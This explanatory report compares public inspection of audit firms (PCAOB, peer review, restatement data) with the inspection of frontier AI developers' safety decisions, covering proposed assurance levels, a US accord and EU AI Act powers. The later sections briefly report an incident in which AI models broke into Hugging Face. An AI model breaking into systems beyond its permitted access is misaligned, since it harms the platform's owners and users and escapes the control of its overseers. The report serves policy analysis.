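# Lessons from audit firm inspections for inspecting frontier AI developers' safety processes

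## How audit firms came to be inspected

An audit firm is an accounting firm that gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements present its finances fairly. Since the early 2000s, public bodies in many countries have inspected these firms. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this. Its inspectors visit at regular intervals, whether or not they suspect a problem, read the firm's internal records and judge whether the auditors did the work that the rules require. They seldom establish whether the accounts themselves were wrong. An outside body inspecting the safety work of a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, would similarly have to judge how the developer tested a model and decided to release it, mostly without knowing what harm the model might later do.

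### What an audit is and who pays for it

US law requires public companies, those whose securities ordinary investors can buy, to have independent accountants audit their financial statements every year. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) explains that auditors examine a sample of the evidence behind the figures rather than recheck every transaction. They give a written opinion on whether the statements are fair "in all material respects", which means free of errors large enough to matter to an investor. At larger companies they also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, which is the set of approvals, reconciliations and other checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. An audit of one company for one year is called an engagement, and the auditors document it in a file of work papers.

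The company hires and pays the auditor, although the audit opinion mainly serves people outside the company. This is because a large company has many thousands of shareholders and lenders, and most of them have too little at stake to pay for their own audits. They also have no general right to read the company's ledgers. A single audit bought by the company serves them all, and the shareholders bear the cost anyway, since it comes out of the company's money.

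Companies pay the auditors who check their figures, and a company that dislikes hard questions can look for another firm. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also introduced public inspections, made the audit committee, a group of independent directors on the company's board, responsible for hiring the auditor, but the company still pays the fee.

Investors mostly can't tell good audits from bad ones, so competition can't be relied on to correct for this. An audit opinion consists largely of standard wording, and nearly every company gets a favourable one. Auditors must also describe the most difficult matters they dealt with, but they write that description themselves. A careful audit and a careless one can therefore produce much the same document, and the differences are recorded in work papers that the audit firm keeps private.

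Waiting doesn't reliably reveal a careless audit either. Such an audit does no visible harm if the accounts were correct, and if they were wrong, the error may take years to surface. Only then does the company issue a restatement, a correction of financial statements it has already published. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a survey of 47 studies, identifies the lack of observable measures of audit quality as a main obstacle for researchers trying to find out whether outside checks improve it.

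### When audit firms reviewed one another

For about 25 years, the American audit profession relied on peer review, in which one audit firm examines another. Its origins go back to the 1960s, when several large companies collapsed, raising doubts about their auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, took disciplinary action, and the large firms began to review each other occasionally.

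Frauds at the companies Equity Funding and Penn Central then brought the question to Congress. In 1976 one congressional subcommittee criticised the SEC's "hands-off approach" to the profession. Another called for an inspection programme under the SEC, the General Accounting Office or a special agency. That proposal did not win a majority. The profession's national association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), responded in 1977 with a voluntary programme in which participating firms underwent a review at least every three years.

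Too few firms joined the voluntary review programme. After another run of corporate failures, the SEC threatened to start government inspections if the profession kept rejecting compulsory reviews. Large firms supported compulsory reviews but small firms opposed them, and the AICPA's members voted them down once before accepting them in January 1988. From 1989, firms with public company clients had to join the branch of the programme that made its results available to the public.

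Compulsory or not, the reviews were still done by peers. According to Löhlein, a firm could request a team put together by the AICPA or an association of accounting firms, or it could have another audit firm do the whole review. More than 90 percent of firms chose another audit firm.

Peer review of public company audits ended after the scandals of 2001 and 2002. Accounting frauds came to light at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, both audited by Arthur Andersen. Around the same time, Deloitte & Touche, one of Andersen's main competitors, had reviewed Andersen and given it a clean report. Within months Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which transferred the review of public company audits from the profession to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Audits of private companies are still subject to peer review, so many firms now go through both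 peer review and PCAOB inspection.

### The PCAOB's legal basis

The PCAOB (2026) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation that Congress established to oversee the audits of public companies. Its private form was meant to spare it the administrative burdens of a federal agency, but its work is governmental in substance. It registers audit firms, writes the standards they must follow, inspects them and disciplines them, but does not itself audit their clients. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, appoints its board members and approves its budget, and has recently changed both.

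How often a firm is inspected depends on how many public companies it audits. The statute, which PolicyRisk's *Inspections of Registered Public Accounting Firms* reproduces in full, calls these companies "issuers", roughly those that have sold securities to the public. A firm that regularly provides audit reports for more than 100 issuers is inspected every year, and one that does so for 100 or fewer is inspected at least every three years. The Board may adjust these intervals by rule, and it can hold a special inspection on its own initiative or at the SEC's request. The Center for Audit Quality counted only 11 firms above the 100-issuer threshold at the end of 2020.

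In each inspection, the inspectors must review selected engagements and evaluate the firm's quality control system. The Board may select engagements that are already the subject of a lawsuit. The quality control system, which newer standards call a system of quality management, consists of the firm's policies, staffing, monitoring and corrective procedures for producing sound audits.

The law also reaches foreign audit firms through their clients. If a foreign authority prevents the Board from fully inspecting a company's auditor for two years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in that company's securities on US markets.

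### One inspection, step by step

Inspectors start by choosing which of a firm's audits to review. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, the inspectors select some audits because they look risky and others at random, usually from those the firm completed most recently. The firm has no say in the selection. Within each audit, the inspectors review only certain areas, such as revenue or the valuation of hard-to-price assets. They favour areas that are complex, that carry a high risk of misstatement, or where inspectors keep finding problems.

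The firm next receives a data request listing the files and background information the inspectors need. Fieldwork on one engagement usually takes about a week. The inspectors read the work papers for the areas they have chosen and interview the people who did the audit. This is feasible because a rule requires the work papers to contain enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained, what it concluded, and who did and reviewed the work. An outsider can therefore reconstruct the audit from the file or show that the file doesn't support it.

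The inspectors mainly examine the auditor and hardly look at the company being audited. They may interview the chair of the company's audit committee, and in 2020 they spoke to nearly 300 chairs. Otherwise they do not communicate with the company or have direct access to its management or books. They can see only the information the auditor kept and whatever the company has published.

To review the firm's quality management, inspectors may interview its leaders, read management reports and go through a sample of partners' personnel files to see whether the firm rewards good auditing or only winning business. They also study the firm's internal inspection programme, and may compare its verdict on an audit with their own.

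Suppose the auditors relied on a sales report from the client's computer system, and the inspectors find no sign that anyone tested whether the report was complete. This is a potential deficiency, meaning a possible failure to do what the applicable standard requires. The inspectors first raise it with the firm, which may produce further documents. If these don't settle the matter, the inspectors set out their concern in a comment form, and the firm may answer in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the point in the inspection report.

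The Board's staff then write a draft report and send it to the firm, which has 30 days to respond under the Board's rules. After considering the response, the Board can revise the draft or send its inspectors back for more work. Either way, the published report includes the firm's response, as the statute requires (GovInfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). The firm can ask for confidential information to be removed before publication.

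The report becomes final when a majority of the Board votes for it. A firm that objected to an item in the draft and still disagrees with the final version then has a separate 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. The SEC's decision is largely final, because the Act rules out the usual appeal to the courts. If the firm asks for a review, the PCAOB waits until it is over before publishing. Otherwise, it puts the public portion of the report on its website.

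Inspection and reporting take a long time. Slides that PCAOB staff prepared for discussion in summer 2026 include a worked example for an audit firm inspected annually. The audited company's financial year ends on 31 December 2024, and the inspection takes place between April and August 2025. The target date for the public report is 30 June 2026, eighteen months after the date of the accounts.

A published deficiency is not a punishment or a ruling that the firm broke the law, and the Board can't fine anyone based on an inspection report alone. Inspectors may refer a serious matter to the PCAOB's enforcement division, which runs its own investigations. An enforcement case can go to a hearing and end in a fine, or in a suspension or ban from auditing public companies.

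### What the inspection report contains

The report sorts its findings into parts, and much of the research on inspections depends on which part a finding landed in.

| Part | What it lists | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Engagements in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it gave it | Everyone |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules, such as an incomplete audit file | Everyone |
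| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on the auditor's independence | Everyone |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's system of quality management | At first only the firm and regulators |

Newspapers and researchers count the findings in Part I.A. The untested sales report would belong there if it left the auditors without enough evidence for their opinion as a whole. This would be so even if every sale in it was real, because a Part I.A finding concerns the evidence the firm had on the day it signed. The inspection report calls clients "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on instead of naming them, and usually gives their industry. Part I has had lettered sections only since the 2019 inspections, so older studies refer to "Part I findings".

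Part I.B covers failures that do not bear directly on the evidence for the opinion, such as not telling the audit committee something it should have been told. Part I.C can include breaches that the firm found through its own monitoring and reported to the inspectors.

A Part II criticism concerns the firm as a whole. Inspectors base it partly on their direct review of the firm's procedures and partly on whether deficiencies in individual engagements share a cause. The PCAOB warns readers not to infer a Part II criticism from any number of deficiencies in Part I. The criticism stays confidential if the firm addresses it to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. This rule gives firms a reason to act and keeps most of the Board's judgements on quality management out of public view. Remediation is the term for this process, in which the firm corrects a deficiency and its cause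 and the inspector checks the result.

These labels may not last. The PCAOB staff slides of summer 2026 outline a report with one public and one non-public portion, and a severity scale in place of the lettered parts. The most severe grade for an engagement would be "Audit Failure / Not Independent". The slides are for discussion, and the Board has not adopted them as policy.

### The scale of the work, and two other bodies

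In 2024 the PCAOB inspected over 230 firms and reviewed over 900 engagements, according to its *Investor Bulletin* (2025). Seventy-eight of the firms were outside the United States, including some in mainland China and Hong Kong. The totals include audits of broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. For public companies alone, the PCAOB's *Staff Update 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives 171 firms and over 800 audits. The totals fell slightly in 2025, to over 200 firms and over 880 engagements, again including broker-dealer audits, according to Accounting Today's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026), which cites the Board's annual report.

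PCAOB inspections concentrate on a few firms. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) together audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the market value of all US public companies. The PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each of them in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. It reviewed 29 at BDO and 27 at Grant Thornton, the next two firms.

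The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the United Kingdom and inspects their work. It publishes findings on the country's largest audit firms, and covered twelve of them in its 2023-24 and 2024-25 inspection cycles.

The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) is an association of audit regulators from around the world. It surveys its members once a year about what their inspections found, but doesn't inspect firms itself. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the 2025 survey was the fourteenth.

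## How an AI developer compares with an audit firm

In auditing, a company prepares its accounts and an audit firm judges them. A frontier AI developer both builds its models and decides whether they are safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release to customers. An inspector can therefore treat the developer as the counterpart of either the audit firm or the audited company, and the lessons of audit inspection carry over differently in each case.

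### Direct inspection and overseen audit

An AI developer can be compared to an audit firm. Its staff test a model, write up the results and recommend what to do, and a senior manager or a committee approves. This produces a risk decision, which is a documented judgment that a model or a change is safe enough to train, use internally or release. The developer makes these decisions repeatedly under its safety management system, which consists of its policies, roles, tests, monitoring and corrective procedures for controlling its models' risks. In an arrangement that can be called direct inspection, a public inspector selects some of these decisions, reads the files, interviews the people involved and judges whether the evidence supported each decision on the day the developer made it.

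Suppose the developer is like the audited company. A private auditor examines the developer and gives an opinion, and a public body inspects the auditor's file, much as the PCAOB inspects an engagement. The public body oversees auditors but doesn't audit developers itself. This arrangement can be called overseen audit.

| In auditing | Direct inspection | Overseen audit |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The developer, as builder of the model | The developer |
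| The audit firm | The developer, as judge of the model's safety | A private AI auditor |
| One engagement | One risk decision | One audit of the developer |
| The PCAOB | A public inspector | A public overseer of auditors |
| A Part I.A finding | The developer lacked enough evidence for its decision | The auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion |

A major difference between inspecting an AI developer directly and inspecting an audit firm is that the developer judges its own product and loses sales if it concludes that a release must wait. Wanting to keep a client can bias an audit firm too, but the firm doesn't sell the client's products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

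PCAOB inspectors can work without access to the client's books because the auditor, an outsider, has already collected the evidence. An AI developer's file contains evidence gathered by the developer itself, which has an interest in the results. An inspector can use the file to find missing work, but checking whether the recorded results are right requires repeating some of the tests. The inspector would therefore need access to the models as well as the files.

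Overseen audit keeps the roles separate, but it puts the public body one step further from the developer. The audit record mostly concerns how audit firms behave once someone inspects them, so it is evidence about how developers might behave under direct inspection, but about AI auditors if the audit is overseen. Under overseen audit, the record therefore bears on safety only if better auditors lead developers to make better decisions.

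### A proposal to audit developers and oversee their auditors

Brundage and colleagues make a detailed case for overseen audit. They define frontier AI auditing as outside experts verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. For example, auditors might confirm how much computing power a training run used. Verification and evaluation both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best at the time.

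The proposed audits cover four groups of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a correct finding about one model can mislead readers about the rest. For example, a developer may control its public chatbot well but neglect an internal tool with wider permissions.

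Because some audits can go deeper than others, the proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
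| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; deeper model access, decision records, staff interviews | Sloppy work; selective reporting of good test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
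| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues want all frontier AI audited at AAL-1 or higher, and the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an independent evaluator, among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. These dates and the cost figures are loose estimates.

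AAL-2 is closest to the work PCAOB inspectors are used to. In one sample conclusion at this level, the auditor reproduced the developer's own capability tests and confirmed that staff had followed the release procedure. Like a Part I.A finding, this conclusion is about whether someone did the required work, not whether the model will cause harm.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to oversee the auditors of AI developers. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with new kinds of model, and they see a danger in giving one institution too much power over AI oversight. They also worry that audits in a purely private market could become an empty show of compliance. The proposed body would set baseline standards, accredit auditors, check their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also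 fine auditors or refer serious violations for enforcement. A government would give final approval to its standards, but the body could pay more than government salaries to compete with AI companies for staff.

One inspection method proposed for study is re-performance, in which a different auditor with the same access repeats the audit. This would go further than a PCAOB inspection, where inspectors read the audit file and question the audit team. Re-performance would show whether two competent auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which is worth knowing in a field with few settled methods.

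Developers also need a reason to accept audits. Brundage and colleagues expect some demand for audits from business customers and insurers, but note that some developers sell little or nothing to outside customers. They recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence, but leave open how a wider legal requirement should work. Auditors need some protection too, because a small evaluation group may refuse to audit the riskiest systems if a developer could sue it over an honest but damaging report.

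The proposal also treats financial auditing as a warning. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both collapsed after their auditors failed to stop frauds, and the public still expects audits to rule out fraud, although auditors promise much less. To prevent similar failures, the proposal includes rules on auditors' independence and how they are paid. But it is still a design, supported by experience in other industries and a few early AI assessments, and its central overseer has no track record in AI.

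### Five conditions behind audit inspection

Audit inspectors can rely on settled standards, many similar engagements to choose from, a recognised sign of failure, a subject that changes slowly and a profession to recruit from. Inspectors of AI developers would have much less of each.

The lack of standards is the most basic problem, since inspectors can't identify a deficiency without a standard to compare against. When the PCAOB started work, it could adopt the auditing standards the profession had already written. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria for frontier AI. Existing regulation also contains few substantive standards and mostly requires companies to have some kind of safety policy.

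An inspector can still check a developer against its own policy, and may find that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run or that the test results don't support the conclusion in the file. These findings can't be used to compare developers, because a company with a vague policy will break it less often than a company with a strict one. Inspecting companies against their own policies also gives each of them a reason to promise less. Inspections can begin this way if someone sets minimum contents for the policies and nobody ranks developers by their number of deficiencies. If the standards are too rigid, developers may satisfy the wording and neglect the risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals fixed and letting the required practices change.

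Audits are also numerous and similar to one another. The PCAOB reviews hundreds a year, and all the auditors follow the same standards. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each releases only a few major ones a year. Including internal research models, previews for business partners, versions for particular customers and changes to safeguards raises the count, but these decisions differ greatly in importance. Relaxing one filter for a small group of users and releasing a far more capable model are both risk decisions, and a rate that counts them equally is a poor measure of danger. The small number of major releases makes statistics less useful, but it also allows an inspector to examine all of them and sample only the other decisions, so the comparison with audit firms still holds if the selection method changes.

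The third condition is a recognised measure of failure. Auditing has restatements, and researchers can check whether they follow audits with deficiencies more often than other audits. AI has incident reports, which are much less uniform. Brundage and colleagues checked their risk categories against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The entries outside their categories involved self-driving cars, which aren't general-purpose AI, and lesser harms such as invented citations in a machine learning book. Financial auditors also have thresholds for deciding which errors matter, while AI auditors have no agreed threshold for when a change calls for a new review or what counts as a failure.

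Inspectors can work without a measure of failure, because they can find that evidence was missing whether or not harm follows. But researchers need such a measure to check the inspectors themselves. Without it, they can't easily tell whether developers with more deficiencies go on to have more serious incidents. The most severe harms may also be too rare to count, so a year without one is weak evidence of safety. The comparison with audit firms still holds, but it is hard to show that inspecting AI developers works.

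A more practical difficulty is that AI systems can change faster than inspectors publish their reports. In the PCAOB staff's worked example, the public report appears eighteen months after the date of the accounts. If progress continued, a model that was the best in the world when a developer made a risk decision would by then be more than a year behind, and would no longer count as frontier AI under Brundage and colleagues' definition. They warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer can give a model new tools or change its filters without changing the model itself.

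One proposal is to examine different things at different intervals. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and would review releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the system's behaviour continuously, and a certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level when the facts it was based on changed. An inspector who copied the PCAOB's timetable would be too slow to protect anyone from a particular model. The timetable would be less of a problem for inspecting how the developer makes decisions, because its release procedures usually outlast individual models.

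The rule that an experienced outsider must be able to follow an audit file depends on the profession having many such people. AI audits need knowledge of model testing, security and governance, and sometimes of fields such as biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues describe a small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in the companies they would examine. They propose tiered accreditation, specialist subcontractors and extra training for academics. The European Union has the same shortage in government. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates AI models.

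This shortage limits how many developers inspectors can cover and how deeply. Overseen audit makes the shortage worse because it needs qualified people at both the auditor and the overseer. Money is less of a constraint, since at the proposal's estimate of $1 million or more each, AAL-2 audits of six developers would cost at least $6 million, a small sum for companies of this kind.

### The White House accord and American law

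The United States has adopted private auditing for AI developers without a body to oversee the auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Later White House statements list SpaceX in place of xAI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved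 and make sure the company acts on them.

Public companies have much the same structure for their accounts, but the PCAOB also inspects their auditors. The accord's four layers include no body that inspects the auditor. Trump told reporters that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

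The accord itself contained no deadlines. The companies agreed the first ones with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026.

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls; try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord |

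The deadline applies only to hiring the auditors. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitment on board committees is even looser, because the White House's wording is that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

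A company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The published commitments also don't assign the audits an assurance level, so an auditor could claim to have assessed the controls after a few weeks with ordinary access to a model or after a year with full access. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads as keeping a stricter federal regime possible.

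Congress has not created such a regime. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Khan (2026) discusses it in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* alongside an OpenAI proposal for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The same week, Trump signed an executive order whose main mechanism for frontier models, a government review before release, was also voluntary (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). By the end of September, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

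Brundage and colleagues compared the main state laws on frontier AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with their own list of risks. Both laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms such as emotional dependence. Discussing AI regulation more generally, they describe transparency requirements for developers above certain thresholds and protections for whistleblowers, and suggest that legislators could add compulsory audits. Published policies would give an inspector something to check, but a duty to publish doesn't by itself require anyone to inspect the developer's files.

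Private lawsuits can also lead to sanctions. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball reports that the lawyers behind a class action over the incident cite SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, to argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. An inspector can find weak evidence before any harm happens, whereas a lawsuit like this one begins afterwards.

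### Inspection powers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials powers closer to direct inspection. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can start by requiring any provider of such a model to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model.

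Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before asking for access, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing, safeguards and other procedures, which lets it see parts of the safety management system.

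The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to request the model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure it runs on. They can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. They may also appoint independent experts to do this. PCAOB inspectors have no comparable access to the audited company. The EU's powers approach AAL-3 in technical depth, but AAL-3 also involves years of continuous monitoring.

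Sanctions follow a separate procedure, as they do at the PCAOB. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can then impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach, which includes withholding requested documents. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, and can keep a model off the market, if there is an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

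The EU AI Act doesn't provide for regular inspections like the PCAOB's. The AI Office can evaluate a model only to fill a gap in the documents or to investigate a systemic risk. The words "in particular" suggest that it doesn't have to wait for an alert, so it could perhaps evaluate the most capable models routinely. The Act wouldn't require it to do so, and a staff of 36 would limit how often it could.

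The AI Office has begun enforcement with formal requests for information, the first of which it sent on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that the Office expects providers either to have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The code therefore gives inspectors some of the standards that are otherwise missing. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, it fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms.

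The Hugging Face incident shows why the lack of routine visits matters. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He called for the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, but a regular inspector would also look at developers nobody has complained about.

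### Developer A

A hypothetical company, Developer A, makes these arrangements easier to compare. Each year it makes 40 risk decisions about whether to release a new model, let staff use a model internally, or change the safeguards or tools of a model already in use. It had adequate evidence at the time for 36 of these decisions but not for the other 4, so its true deficiency rate is 10 percent.

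In one of the 4 cases, Developer A concluded that a model could give no serious help with cyberattacks even if someone bypassed its safeguards. But its staff had tested the model only with the safeguards switched on, so the results reveal little about what it could do without them. An inspector could find this mistake in the file without knowing whether anyone would ever misuse the model.

The inspector doesn't know that 4 decisions rest on weak evidence, or which ones they are. Weak evidence doesn't make a model dangerous. All 4 decisions may turn out to be harmless, and one of the 36 well-supported decisions may still lead to an incident. The figures are chosen for easy arithmetic and don't estimate any real developer's record.

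Under direct inspection, a public inspector would choose some of the 40 decisions and read their files. Under overseen audit, a private auditor would examine Developer A first, and the overseer would check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. If the auditor never looked at the cyberattack decision, the auditor's file might not show that the test was missing. The overseer could still criticise the auditor for examining too little, but it would not learn what was wrong at Developer A.

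## Process findings and outcome findings

Developer A's file on the cyberattack decision shows that nobody tested the model with its safeguards off. An inspector who reports this makes a process finding, which means that required work was missing or inadequate, whether or not harm followed. If criminals later bypassed the safeguards and used the model to break into a bank, the inspector could make an outcome finding, which is based on the bad result. In auditing, the bad result is a misstatement in the accounts, which investors usually learn about through a restatement.

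### Good and bad work, good and bad results

Careless work often does no harm, and things sometimes go wrong even when the work was careful. Suppose again that an auditor relies on a sales report from the client's computer system.

If she tests the report and the accounts are right, there is no problem. She may also test it properly and still approve wrong accounts, for instance because managers and a customer forged matching documents. An audit promises reasonable assurance, not certainty, so she hasn't necessarily broken any standard. If she skips the test and the report happens to be accurate, the accounts are right by luck. If she skips it and the report contains invented sales, the accounts are wrong, and the company eventually has to restate them if someone finds out.

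An inspector who judges the work would criticise an auditor whenever she skipped a required test. An inspector who judges the results would criticise her whenever the accounts she audited were wrong. They would disagree if she did the test and the accounts were still wrong, or if she skipped it and the accounts were right.

The PCAOB judges the auditor's work, so an auditor who did inadequate work can get a Part I.A finding even if the accounts contain no misstatements. IFIAR, the association of audit regulators, defended this approach in 2016, arguing that a company's managers prepare the accounts, so misstatements are better evidence about the managers than about the auditor. Regulators instead check whether the auditor did the work that should bring a material misstatement to light if the accounts contain one.

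*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) quotes IFIAR's statement and supports it with a thought experiment. Two auditors issue the same standard favourable opinion, one after doing almost no work and the other after following every standard. Both clients' accounts are fine, so both opinions are correct, and the idle auditor looks better on results alone because he is cheaper. As an illustration, if 3 in 100 companies draw up seriously wrong accounts, an auditor who approves every company's accounts without looking at them is right 97 percent of the time.

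Doxey and colleagues nevertheless want to judge audits by results. They define audit quality as how accurately and reliably audits identify material misstatements, and they value the auditor's procedures only as a means to that end. In their view, the idle auditor worries us because he would miss an error when one came along, which is a worry about his accuracy over many audits. Outsiders can't tell how likely a particular audit was to miss an error, but they can estimate how often auditors approve wrong accounts across the whole market by counting restatements. (One of the four researchers holds a professorship named after the audit firm EY and acknowledges its financial support.)

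They also tested what the directors who hire auditors care about. Seventeen audit committee members each made 12 choices between two hypothetical audit teams. The teams' past accuracy explained more of these choices than any other feature, including their PCAOB inspection record, although its lead over good communication wasn't statistically significant. But participants saw each team's accuracy over its last ten audits, while real audit committees know only which errors have come to light.

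### Restatements among inspected audits

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, has counted how often inspected audits led to a serious restatement, in which the company has to disclose that investors can no longer rely on its earlier accounts. *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?* (Teitelbaum, 2024) gives the figures for US firms that the PCAOB inspected annually. Inspectors reviewed 4,668 engagements from 2009 to 2022 and judged 1,451 (31 percent) deficient. Only 37 of the 4,668 (0.8 percent) led to a serious restatement.

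The 2025 inspections look similar. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) records one restatement among 312 audits, although there has been little time to find errors in such recent accounts.

Teitelbaum, who works for the Center, concludes that these firms' opinions are "confirmed by the inspections process 99 percent of the time". This treats an opinion as correct if no serious restatement followed. But PCAOB inspectors don't have access to the client's books and review only some areas of each audit, so they can't confirm that the accounts are right. In 1,451 engagements they concluded that the auditor hadn't done enough to support the opinion. An error leads to a restatement only if someone finds it, so there would be 37 serious restatements whether the other 4,631 sets of accounts were all correct or several hundred contained errors nobody had found.

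A better argument supports the Center's view. A firm that learns an audit was deficient has to correct the problem, which can mean doing the missing work late. If skipped tests often left serious errors undetected, the late tests should uncover them. Doxey and colleagues cite data on all inspected firms from August 2004 to July 2021. In that period, the PCAOB found 4,412 audits deficient and uncovered 233 restatements, about 5 for every 100 deficient audits. Since the inspectors deliberately chose many risky audits, this is some evidence that the accounts behind most deficient audits were sound.

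The late tests would be stronger evidence if someone other than the original auditor did them. The firm that corrects the work also signed the opinion, so finding an error would embarrass it. The PCAOB (2025) reports that companies made serious restatements at a rate of about 3 percent a year from 2005 to 2024. Just under 30 percent of these restatements followed a change of auditor in the previous year, while 11 percent of all companies change auditors in a typical year. New auditors may find errors their predecessors missed, but the figures don't prove this, because companies in trouble may also change auditors more often.

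Doxey and colleagues review several estimates of how much misstatement stays hidden, and the estimates vary widely. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, which came under closer scrutiny after the firm collapsed, and estimated that 41 percent of companies had been materially misstating their accounts before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg surveyed executives anonymously about the previous five years. None admitted to fraud when asked directly. When the question was placed in a list of harmless statements, so that no individual answer could reveal fraud, the estimated share rose to 12.4 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.2 to 23.6 percent.

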